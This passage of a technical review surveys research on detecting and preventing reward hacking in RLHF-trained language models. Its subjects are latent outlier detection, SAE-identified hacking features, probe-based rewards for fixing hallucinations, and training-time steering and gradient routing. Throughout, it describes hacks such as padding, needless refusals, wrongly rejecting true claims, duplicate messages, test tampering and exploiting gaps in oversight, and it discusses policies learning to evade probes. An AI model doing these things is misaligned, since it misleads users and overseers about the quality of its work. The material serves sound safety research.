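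log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − β · (KL_A + KL_B).

The first part is the ordinary objective, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each KL term measures how far the distribution of s for an answer is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the weight of this penalty. A number in s that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer carries no information and adds nothing to the KL term. If the model gives it a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for some answer, the KL term rises by 2.3. Recording a detail in s therefore improves the objective only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

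This should filter out details unrelated to the raters' choices. It is less clear that it helps with length, which often predicts those choices and is easy to record.

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, in one version with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, and then used the smaller models to train a policy. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's proxy reward kept rising late in training while the simulated raters' score fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising. This is good evidence of a real improvement in that setting, since training never optimised the simulated raters' score directly.

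They also noticed that overoptimised policies produced answers whose s lay far from those of the starting model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this into a test for reward hacking. They compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of s over the starting model's answers, and then measure each new answer's Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

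The formula measures distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose s consists of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer that is 2 units from the mean on only the first number has D = 1, which is ordinary. An answer that is 2 units from the mean on only the second has D = 4. If the starting model's answers follow a bell curve, a distance of at least 4 occurs about 3 times in 10,000. The test flags an answer when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and the share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). Because the method uses the whole representation at once, it doesn't identify a particular feature or circuit, or which shortcut the policy has found.

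The 2025 experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, or verbose and repetitive. The hacked answers were consistently the outliers in InfoRM's representation, but outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably match the hacked answers. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

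The same distance can also serve as a penalty during training:

r′ = r − γD.

Like the usual KL penalty, the distance penalty keeps the policy near the starting model. But it penalizes changes in s, the reward model's internal representation of an answer, so the policy can reword its answers freely as long as s doesn't change. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 judged that InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

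Miao and colleagues also cite the low MOP of policies trained with the distance penalty as evidence that the penalty reduces hacking. This is circular because MOP is computed from the same distance that training minimised. The win rates are better evidence, although GPT-4 both judged the answers and labelled the hacks.

A more basic problem is that unusual answers and hacked answers are not the same. An answer much better than anything the starting model could write may also be an outlier, and the penalty would discourage it. If the starting model already flatters its users, flattery falls within the normal range and goes undetected.

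### Recovering the reward from a policy's behaviour

An auditor may have access to a finished policy but not to the reward model used to train it. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of the reward inside the policy by training probes on SAE features from small RLHF-tuned models. In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues instead reconstructed the reward from the policy's answers, then used an SAE to decompose the reconstruction.

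The reconstruction works like a line-up. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting model. A new network R gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to pick out the trained policy's answer, using

P(answer i is the trained policy's) = exp(R(i)) / Σⱼ exp(R(j)).

If the trained policy's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, this probability is e²/(e² + 4), or 65%. The approach relies on RLHF multiplying each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, as it does in theory. The scores that best identify the trained policy's answer in the line-up then match the original rewards, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

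Beigi and colleagues tested this on policies they had trained from Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The reconstructed network had 98 million parameters and learned from about 50,000 prompts. Its rank correlation with the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but their results give it as the maximum.) They then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred these to the original policies in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

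The reconstruction therefore predicts behaviour well, but it may not use the same features as the original reward model, because the network can use anything that distinguishes the two policies. If RLHF made a policy use more bullet points as a side effect, bullet points would help the network tell the policies apart, and it would treat them as rewarded.

The SAE reads the reconstructed network's last layer before the score. Since the score is a weighted sum of that layer, each SAE feature adds ωᵢfᵢ points, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and ωᵢ is a fixed weight. To find the features behind a hack, Beigi and colleagues take roughly 100 to 500 answers known to be hacked and compute

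Hᵢ = (average contribution on hacked answers − average on all answers) / standard deviation on all answers.

A feature counts as a hacking feature if it adds points on hacked answers and its H exceeds 2. Suppose a padding feature adds 0.9 points on hacked answers and 0.3 on answers in general, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its H is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3, so it counts as a hacking feature. A helpfulness feature that adds 1.5 points on hacked answers and 1.4 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has an H of 0.25. It adds more points on hacked answers than the padding feature does, but only slightly more than it adds on answers in general, so the method leaves it in place.

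The method selected 22 features for length, which fall into four groups according to GPT-4o's descriptions: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. It selected 19 for excessive refusal, including features for stock refusals and hedging. Ranking answers by the total contribution of the selected features placed a hacked answer above an unhacked one 88% of the time for length and 86% for refusals, compared with 79% and 63% for a simple heuristic. Beigi and colleagues also claim over 90% precision in identifying hacking, but that figure does not appear in any of their tables.

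The reconstructed reward now has a clean part and a hacking part, and they tried four ways to retrain the policy:

- Clean reward: train on the clean part alone.
- Hacking penalty: train on the clean part minus η times the hacking part.
- Hacking limit: train on the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a ceiling, usually 10–20% of its original level. The penalty rises automatically whenever the average exceeds the ceiling.
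- Distillation: sample 16 answers per prompt, keep the one that scores best under the hacking penalty, discard it if its hacking part is still too large, and fine-tune on the rest without reinforcement learning.

A padded answer might get 2 clean points and 1.5 hacking points, and a concise one 1.8 and 0.2. The original reward scores the padded answer higher, by 3.5 to 2, and so does the clean reward, by 2 to 1.8. With the hacking penalty at η = 1, the concise answer scores higher, by 1.6 to 0.5.

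These are the results alongside some of the baselines:

| | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Longer and worse answers | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 35% | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 32% | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | – | 14.5% |
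| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Hacking penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Hacking limit | 4.35 | 0.45 | 15% | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 24% | 71.8% | 11.5% |

The first two columns come from a synthetic setting with a known true reward. Their sum is the proxy reward, which fell from 5.38 under ordinary RLHF to 4.79 with the hacking penalty, while the true reward rose by 0.86. We would expect this pattern if the policy had given up exploits and improved its answers, and the pattern doesn't depend on the SAE's own readings. The policy refused about two thirds fewer harmless prompts, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Beigi and colleagues rank distillation last of their four methods, even though it has the highest win rate at equal length and needs far less computation.

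These results don't show how much the SAE contributed. Beigi and colleagues report no comparison that drops the same number of randomly chosen features, which would show whether the selection matters. The list of hacking features is also fixed before retraining, so a longer run might produce a new exploit in the part labelled clean. The method also needs examples of the hack, so someone must already have noticed it.

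### Duplicate messages in Diplomacy

SAE features can also reveal a hack that nobody has labelled. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. A program computed the reward, so there was no reward model to inspect. The policy gained or lost 1 point for each supply centre (a scoring territory) it won or lost, with a bonus for holding more centres than it started with. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during the phases when players move their units.

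The message bonus was presumably meant to encourage negotiation. But 50 messages earned as much reward as capturing a centre, and the program didn't check whether they contained anything new. Training also had no KL penalty.

Yan and colleagues studied how behaviour changed by feeding game transcripts to a different language model, Gemma, which had a ready-made SAE with about 262,000 features. They looked for features whose activation on the policy's own text rose or fell during training, and used a language model to describe them. One feature tracked duplicate messages. While investigating it by hand, they found that the policy had also started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both patterns.

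Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar but unrewarded action. If they are right, removing the message bonus might not stop the behavior, and a detector that only examined rewarded actions would miss part of it. Training may instead have made the policy more repetitive in general, with the bonus contributing little. A run without the bonus could distinguish these explanations, but Yan and colleagues don't report one.

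Yan and colleagues used the SAE to analyse text through Gemma's activations, so it provides no evidence about what Qwen computed when it sent a message twice. They studied a single environment, left most causal claims untested and did not use the features to intervene during training.

They tested whether such features help people, which few interpretability studies do. Volunteers saw two short extracts from the games and guessed which came from later in training, with or without a description of a behaviour the SAE had identified. A description of the policy dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because some of the extracts contained no foreign language.

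## Using a probe's reading as the reward

Repairing a reward model makes sense only if its scores are roughly right to begin with. For some behaviours, an accurate reward is impractical to compute during training. Checking every claim in a long answer, for example, takes a person or a strong model with web search, and reinforcement learning needs millions of such checks. Goodfire trained probes to imitate this kind of checker and used their readings as the reward. The Countdown experiment is a warning against this, because a policy rewarded only by a probe got much worse within 100 steps. But Goodfire trained for 360 steps, and its model made fewer false claims.

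### How RLFR works

*Features as Rewards* applies this method, called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The prompts come from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Each prompt asks for as many names, dates and numbers as possible, so a typical answer contains about 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, checked the claims in Gemma's answers using web search and judged 23% to be hallucinations, meaning they were contradicted or apparently made up.

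Goodfire trained four probes on Gemini's labels:

1. The localisation probe decides for each token whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the answer into claims.
2. The classification probe reads the activations across a claim and estimates the probability that it is a hallucination. A reading of 0.7 or more flags the claim.
3. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction replaces the false claim with a true one.
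4. The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the part that was false.

Goodfire's probes are small neural networks that combine activations from many tokens, so they are more complex than a single direction. They are not circuits, and Goodfire did not test whether the activations they read affect what the model writes.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the policy receives a separate prompt containing its answer so far and the suspect claim. It then continues the answer with a short passage that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. Gemma was bad at this before training. Given 1.14 million of its own hallucinations, it maintained 39.5%, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini accepted 69.4% of the retractions but only 14.7% of the corrections.

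The correction probe's reading c and the retraction probe's reading q set the reward:

r = clip(c, 0.1, 0.95) for a correction

r = 0.65 · clip(q − λ, 0.1, 0.95) for a retraction,

where clip keeps a number between the two limits. The starting model also judges the text itself. An unreadable or badly formatted passage earns −0.2. A passage earns nothing if it is vague, refers to the fact-checking set-up or does something other than what the policy announced. A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn at most 0.65.

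Retracting is easier than correcting, so the policy might settle for retracting everything. The term λ counteracts this by making retractions less valuable whenever they exceed 40% of the total:

λ ← λ + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4).

With λ at 0, a retraction with a reading of 0.9 earns 0.585. If 70% of the passages are retractions, λ rises by 0.06 per step, and after five such steps the same retraction earns 0.39. This adjustment seems to have been necessary, because after 60 steps the policy correctly retracted about 50% of the hallucinations the probes had detected but fixed under 3%, fewer than before training. By step 96 it retracted 21% and fixed 10%, and by step 360 it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

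Both reward probes read a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy writes 32 passages for each flagged claim and learns from how each passage's reward compares with the group's average. Each training step uses 32,768 passages, and the full run uses nearly 12 million.

### What the 58% consists of

Goodfire's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts, measured with the probes still running while the trained model answers. Whenever the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 candidate passages and takes a majority vote on whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The candidate with the highest probe reading for the chosen action is added to the answer, and the model continues from there.

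The starting model makes about 17.5 hallucinations per answer. Without help from the probes, the trained model makes 15.8. With the passages inserted into the answer, it makes 9.6. The passages then fix or withdraw 3.1 of these but wrongly reject 0.9 true claims, which Goodfire counts as new errors. That leaves 7.4, or 42% of the starting model's number.

The full results in *Features as Rewards* make it possible to split other set-ups in the same way:

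| | Total reduction | From the model's own answers | From passages in the context | From direct fixes, less damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, passages inserted | 31% | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| Trained model, passages not inserted | 31% | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| Trained model, passages inserted | 57% | 10 | 35 | 12 |
| Same, best of 32 passages | 58% | 10 | 35 | 13 |

More than half of the headline reduction therefore comes from the probes interrupting the unmodified model. Reinforcement learning adds about 26 points, and choosing among 32 passages adds about one more. Goodfire acknowledges in its blog post on *Features as Rewards* that much of the in-context effect comes from the decision to insert the passages, and puts the unmodified model's share at 24.9 points.

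It isn't clear why inserted passages help so much. A correction early in an answer can prevent later claims that build on the error, and may also make the model more careful in general. The model also makes fewer claims per answer with the passages inserted (59.1 instead of 63.4). If the error rate per claim had stayed the same, that drop would account for about 6 of the 35 points.

The 10 points from the model's own answers are the strongest evidence that training changed the policy's behaviour. The reward applied only to the passages, which averaged about 180 tokens, and not to the answers that prompted them. Training the policy to correct claims seems to have also changed how it makes them. It made about as many claims per answer as the starting model (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the 10 points did not come from saying less.

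On answers with passages inserted, the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations (recall), and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations (precision). The policy fixed 22% of the hallucinations the probes caught, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

Goodfire also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the examples used to train the two reward probes. This reduced hallucinations by 39.4% with passages inserted and by 9.6% without, compared with 57% and 31% for RLFR. The fine-tuned model's own answers did not improve. Goodfire evaluated only one fine-tuning run, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reinforcement learning achieved something that imitating the examples did not.

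### What the probes add, and what they cost

The case for probes depends on a model's activations containing information about truth that the model doesn't use when it writes. Goodfire tested this by sampling 256 passages from the untrained model for each caught hallucination. A randomly chosen passage succeeded about 17% of the time. Choosing with the probes raised this to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's own written scores from 1 to 10 raised it to 22%. When Goodfire trained a policy on Gemma's written scores in an earlier version of the project, the policy hallucinated more.

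This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on about 628,000 passages that Gemini had graded using web search, while Gemma as a judge had only a prompt. The probes' better results could come from the labels as much as from access to the activations. A comparison with an ordinary reward model fine-tuned on the same labels would be more informative, but Goodfire doesn't report one. Goodfire argues that probes are too simple to learn many of the wrong rules that a large reward model could learn from the same data.

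The other argument for using a probe is that it costs less. *Features as Rewards* estimates that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, from 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 an hour each. Gemini's web searches would have cost at least $344,064 for the same steps, about 90 times as much. The paper's blog post gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps. The two figures conflict if they measure the same thing, and only the paper includes its calculation.

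Neither figure includes the cost of labeling the data used to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and then graded about 660,000 passages. Assuming one paid search per request at Goodfire's assumed search price, this labeling cost roughly $58,000. On this rough estimate, a single training run with probes costs about a fifth or a sixth as much as using Gemini throughout. The advantage grows if several runs use the same probes.

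### Whether the policy gamed its reward

Several of Goodfire's checks would have revealed an obvious exploit. The number of claims hardly changed, and Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 508 of 999 pairs. Scores on standard tests moved only slightly, from 72.3% to 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, which covers general knowledge. But the benchmark set-up wasn't very reliable. It gave the unmodified Gemma 23.3% on a harder maths test where Google reports 83.8%, so it could easily have missed a loss of ability.

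Goodfire also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained policy's own activations. The passages the probes selected succeeded about 55% of the time when the probes ran on the policy, and almost exactly as often when they ran on the frozen starting model. A deployed system therefore doesn't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory. The policy's representations stayed readable, but the training didn't reward changing them, so the result doesn't show whether the policy would learn to evade the probes if the reward depended on its live activations.

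The blog post on *Features as Rewards* argues that the probes resisted gaming, on the grounds that using their readings to select among many samples could still improve answers after training. But the experiment that scaled this up to 256 samples drew all of them from the untrained model. With the trained model and no insertion, selecting the best of 32 raised the total success rate only from 52% to 55%, compared with a rise from 17% to 31% for the untrained model. Selection still increased the share of outright fixes, from 17% to 23%.

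The gain may be smaller because training made the 32 samples so similar that there was little to choose between them. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to write passages that the probes rate highly whether or not the passages are correct, which would be semantic evasion. Plotting the probes' average reading alongside Gemini's success rate over training would help separate these explanations, since only semantic evasion should make the reading rise without a matching rise in success.

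Gemma did develop one bad habit, which was rejecting true claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged. It kept between 29% and 44% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards. The reward explains this well. The correction and retraction probes were trained only on passages about false claims and did not reward keeping a true one, so rejecting a flagged claim always had the higher expected reward. In the published samples, Gemma says it is not familiar with *Carlson v. Green*, a real Supreme Court case, and does not recognise Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm. The 58% figure already subtracts these errors, but a user who relied on the true claim would still be misled.

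Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same instructions, which makes other exploits harder to detect. If Gemini rates some kind of passage too highly, the probes will learn the same error, the policy will learn to exploit it, and Gemini will grade the result as a success. Goodfire's researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, which should have caught gross errors, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

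Of the 20 randomly chosen samples in the paper, Gemini graded seven as fixed, and most of those deny a specific claim and replace it with a safe generality. In one, Gemma had invented a perfumer for the Brazilian company Natura. The correction said that he did not exist and that Natura relies on in-house teams and outside firms, not on a single identifiable perfumer. Gemini accepted the correction even though it noted that Natura has a prominent in-house perfumer. Replacing an invention with a generality is an improvement for the reader, and it is also what a policy would learn if training favored the easiest text that counts as a correction. Seven examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest where to look for reward hacking.

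### Rewards from sparse-autoencoder features

Goodfire chose its concepts in advance. Researchers can instead search the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has already learned for ones that correlate with success. Two small experiments have used such features as a reward.

The first comes from *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. The experiment used Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in a simulator. A robot usually learns whether it succeeded only at the end of an attempt, so a signal from inside the model at every step would be valuable. The SAE features looked promising at first because they differed between tasks and between phases of a task, and in a small pilot they were associated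 with success.

Without training the robot model, Octo, the researchers sampled several short sequences of actions, scored each by its SAE features and carried out the one with the highest score. This produced much higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. Octo succeeded in all four when run normally, and in three of four when the researchers used their own sampling code without the scores.

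Choosing sequences at random also succeeded once in four episodes, as did choosing by random features. The SAE score therefore did no worse than chance, and the reranking procedure itself probably caused much of the drop in performance, which occurred whichever score was used. Four episodes are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The experiment does show that a signal can rise sharply without any improvement in the outcome, even when no policy has had a chance to learn to exploit it.

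The second experiment rewarded reasoning, and its results are available only as an unreviewed public write-up. The model was Qwen3.5-4B and the task was GSM8K. From 50 answers, the experimenter picked the ten SAE features that were most associated with correct answers and the ten most associated with wrong ones. The internal reward was

R = sum of the ten helpful activations − sum of the ten harmful ones,

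averaged over the answer. On 100 other questions, its correlation with correctness was 0.54. GRPO training then used this reward as a small addition to the ordinary reward for a correct final answer. Unlike Goodfire's probes, the features came from the live policy.

After 100 steps, accuracy on 100 test questions was 76% with the SAE reward and 74% without it, a difference of two questions. A third run replaced the SAE features with a single direction that had a similar correlation with correctness, and ended 11 points below the SAE run. The experimenter concludes that the SAE had isolated the useful part of the signal, while the single direction mixed it with length, style and difficulty. This could be right, but with one run of each kind and only 100 questions, the gap could also be noise.

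In a longer run that gave the SAE reward at every token, accuracy rose from 64% to 83%. It did not move for 232 steps, most of the run, until the experimenter tripled the learning rate. No run combined the higher learning rate with only the ordinary reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the SAE. Accuracy on a harder set of maths problems barely changed.

### Why some internal rewards fail

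Goodfire emphasises calibration. A probe is calibrated if its readings match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the passages with a reading of 0.8 succeed. Calibration is desirable in a reward because it makes partial credit proportional to the chance of success. But a probe is calibrated for a particular collection of text, and training changes the text. Suppose that passages containing the phrase "there is no record of" succeed 90% of the time in the starting model's output, because that model uses the phrase only with good grounds. A probe that reads 0.9 whenever the phrase appears is calibrated on those passages. If the policy then learns to use the phrase everywhere, the readings stay at 0.9 while the success rate falls.

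High accuracy at the start doesn't prevent this either, as the Countdown run showed. Goodfire suggests calling a checker that uses more compute whenever the probe's confidence is low. That would catch ordinary mistakes, but a policy that has learned to exploit the probe writes passages where the probe's confidence is high and its reading is wrong. Some of the checks should therefore go to the passages with the highest readings.

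A causal role inside the model seems to matter less than one might expect. Goodfire did not show that its probes had one, and RLFR still worked. The activations of a frozen copy don't produce the policy's text, so the reward is useful only if the changes that raise the reading also make the text more accurate. In the robot experiment, the features tended to accompany success, but selecting actions to strengthen them did not make the robot succeed.

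The amount of optimisation alone doesn't explain the results. RLFR used far more training than the Countdown run and did not collapse, while the robot's score diverged from success without any training. Goodfire acknowledges that further optimisation might eventually teach its policy to evade the probes. Its penalty for drifting from a reference model would not prevent this indefinitely, because Goodfire reset that reference to the current policy every 192 steps.

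The more obvious difference is that RLFR gave the policy little freedom. It wrote short passages about one claim at a time, and checks on legibility, specificity and the balance between corrections and retractions blocked several easy ways to earn reward. The Countdown policy wrote its whole chain of reasoning with no check other than the probe. Goodfire changed all of these conditions together with the frozen copy, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Repeating the run without the judges, and again with live probes, would test this directly.

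RLFR also had the advantage that no other part of its reward encouraged hallucination, so the policy lost no reward by being honest. This advantage would be missing in most cases of reward hacking, such as when a coding model earns full marks by tampering with its tests.

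## Constraining activations and gradients during fine-tuning

Even when an exploit is rewarded, researchers can leave the reward unchanged and alter what the model learns from it. During training, they can add or remove a direction in the activations, choose which weights an example updates, or penalise changes in some internal quantity.

Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a fixed set of texts. Only three of the methods below have results from reinforcement learning: gradient routing, in a small grid game; the energy-loss penalty, in ordinary RLHF; and inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt and uses no interpretability. Nearly all the interpretability methods use directions or sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features. The exception is SHIFT, which edits a circuit in the strict sense, but in a small classifier.

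### Splitting a gradient into labelled parts

Goodfire's essay on intentional design gives the example of training a model on many texts that solve arithmetic problems correctly in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate. A coding rollout that solves most of a problem and then edits the last failing test similarly mixes useful behavior with unwanted behavior.

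To see what a text would teach, Goodfire gives each SAE feature i a score:

sᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ · (vᵢ · g),

where fᵢ is the feature's activation, vᵢ its direction and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. A feature with an activation of 3 and an inner product of −0.2 scores −0.6 on that token. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative score means that the update would strengthen the feature.

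In the pirate example, the update affected features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also one for transitional phrases beginning with "So" and one for encouraging language. A user could then ask in plain words for less pirate speech, or a language model could use written principles to decide what to keep from each text. However, a feature that is inactive on a text scores zero, even if the update would start to activate it.

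Acting on the scores is harder than computing them. Goodfire warns that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails. A toy model shows how the concept can still be learned through another feature. Suppose two features, a and b, both produce pirate speech, with a total strength of p = a + 0.5b. Both start at 0, and the training target is p = 1. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error ends with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. If researchers project a out of every gradient, a stays at 0, but increasing b still reduces the error, so b grows until it reaches 2. The model then produces just as much pirate speech as it would have without the projection, although learning starts at a fifth of the usual speed.

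Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, also explained in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that later layers can still learn the behaviour if you remove the gradient halfway through the network. Goodfire's principle is therefore to change the training problem so that learning the unwanted behaviour no longer reduces the loss, rather than working against gradient descent.

The essay doesn't include the algorithms that are supposed to keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate speech, and it gives no results for this example. In the interview, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam gave commercial and safety reasons for withholding work. McGrath also said that nobody should use these techniques to train a frontier model yet.

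### Removing a direction, or adding it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further than projecting the gradient. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as removing a set of directions from the activations in both the forward and the backward pass, so the model has to make its predictions without the concept while it learns. This should help in the case Nanda described, where the data fit a good rule and a bad rule about equally well. It doesn't help in the toy model, because the text requires pirate speech and b can still supply it.

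Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors introduced the opposite approach, preventative steering. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a difference between two averages:

φ = average h on answers with the trait − average h on answers without it.

Researchers steer with this vector at one layer during fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

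The toy model shows why adding a trait during training can keep the model from learning it. If researchers add 1 to p throughout training, the steering accounts for all the pirate speech in the text, so the error is zero and neither a nor b changes. When they remove the steering after training, p returns to 0. The strength has to be about right. Adding 0.6 leaves 0.4 for the weights to learn, while adding 1.5 makes the weights learn −0.5, so the finished model would avoid pirate speech more than it did originally.

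Riché and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they replaced the vector with a small trained add-on called an inoculation adapter. With the adapter attached, the loss on the training data was lower from the start, which leaves less for the weights to learn.

One study compared steering, CAFT and a KL penalty in nine set-ups across five model families. Each training set combined a wanted and an unwanted trait. One set-up trained Qwen2.5-7B on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

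On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off than CAFT between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The KL penalty did worst, even though Riché and colleagues chose the best of three strengths for each set-up. The confidence intervals are too wide to say how far this ranking would hold elsewhere. But CAFT's weak result fits the toy model, because every training set demonstrated the unwanted trait directly.

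The KL penalty performed much better in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), where it and persona-vector steering each reduced emergent misalignment by about 95%. The choice of test may explain the disagreement. Riché and colleagues point out that a method that blocks all generalisation will score well if the only aim is to stop a narrow habit from spreading. Their own tests also required the wanted trait to generalise. *In-Training Defenses* did find that the KL penalty seriously hindered learning when the task required a large change in behaviour. It recommended mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data, which requires no interpretability.

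Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked at what else steering changes. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the models expressed the trained trait at a rate of 89% to 100%. These are the results at full strength, along with the rate at which harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded:

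| Model and trained trait | Trait with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

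Steering only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals appeared at steering strengths of up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated at a rate above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this.

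The side effect here was mostly welcome, but the usual checks would not have detected it. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of steering strengths. The safety tests also gave conflicting results. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on sycophancy, steering left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

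All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the explanation for why steering works doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Consider a model that chooses between a hack and an honest attempt, and let p now be the probability of the hack. If supervised training shows it a hack, the push towards hacking is proportional to 1 − p. Steering that raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore cuts the push from 0.9 to 0.1. In reinforcement learning, the model has to sample the hack before it can learn from it. With the simplest update rule, the average push is

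p(1 − p) · (reward for the hack − reward for the honest attempt).

The push is 0.09 times the difference in reward at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 times the difference, nearly three times as strong. Steering would have to make the hack almost certain before it reduced the push, and the policy would then sample very few attempts without the hack to learn from.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, relies on the same idea and has been tested in reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. That figure measures how far misbehaviour spread, not how often the model hacked. Riché and colleagues also warn that the prompt can shift exploration towards unwanted strategies, and adding a hacking vector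 while the policy samples would presumably do the same. In some cases, inoculation makes the behaviour conditional on the prompt without removing it, so similar prompts can bring it back after training.

### Confining a behaviour to weights that can be deleted

Researchers can also let the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but only in a part of the network that they later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by giving each training example a mask m for selected parts of the network. If a part outputs z, the network uses

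z′ = m·z + (1 − m)·stop(z),

where stop(z) has the same value as z but passes no gradient back. The value of z′ is always z, so the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. With m = 1 the example updates that part normally, and with m = 0 no update passes back through it.

One reinforcement learning experiment includes a simple form of reward hacking. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and the designers want it to reach the diamond. In some episodes, the program that assigns the reward can't identify the square the agent reached, and the agent can tell in advance which squares the program can identify. The ordinary reward is −1 for reaching a ghost the program can identify and +1 for reaching the diamond or a ghost it can't identify. Agents trained on this reward learned to avoid ghosts the program could identify and to go to nearby ghosts it couldn't.

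For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the network one module for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the program could identify the square, the episode updated only the matching module and the gate that chooses between modules. Other episodes updated the network normally. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With oversight of 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

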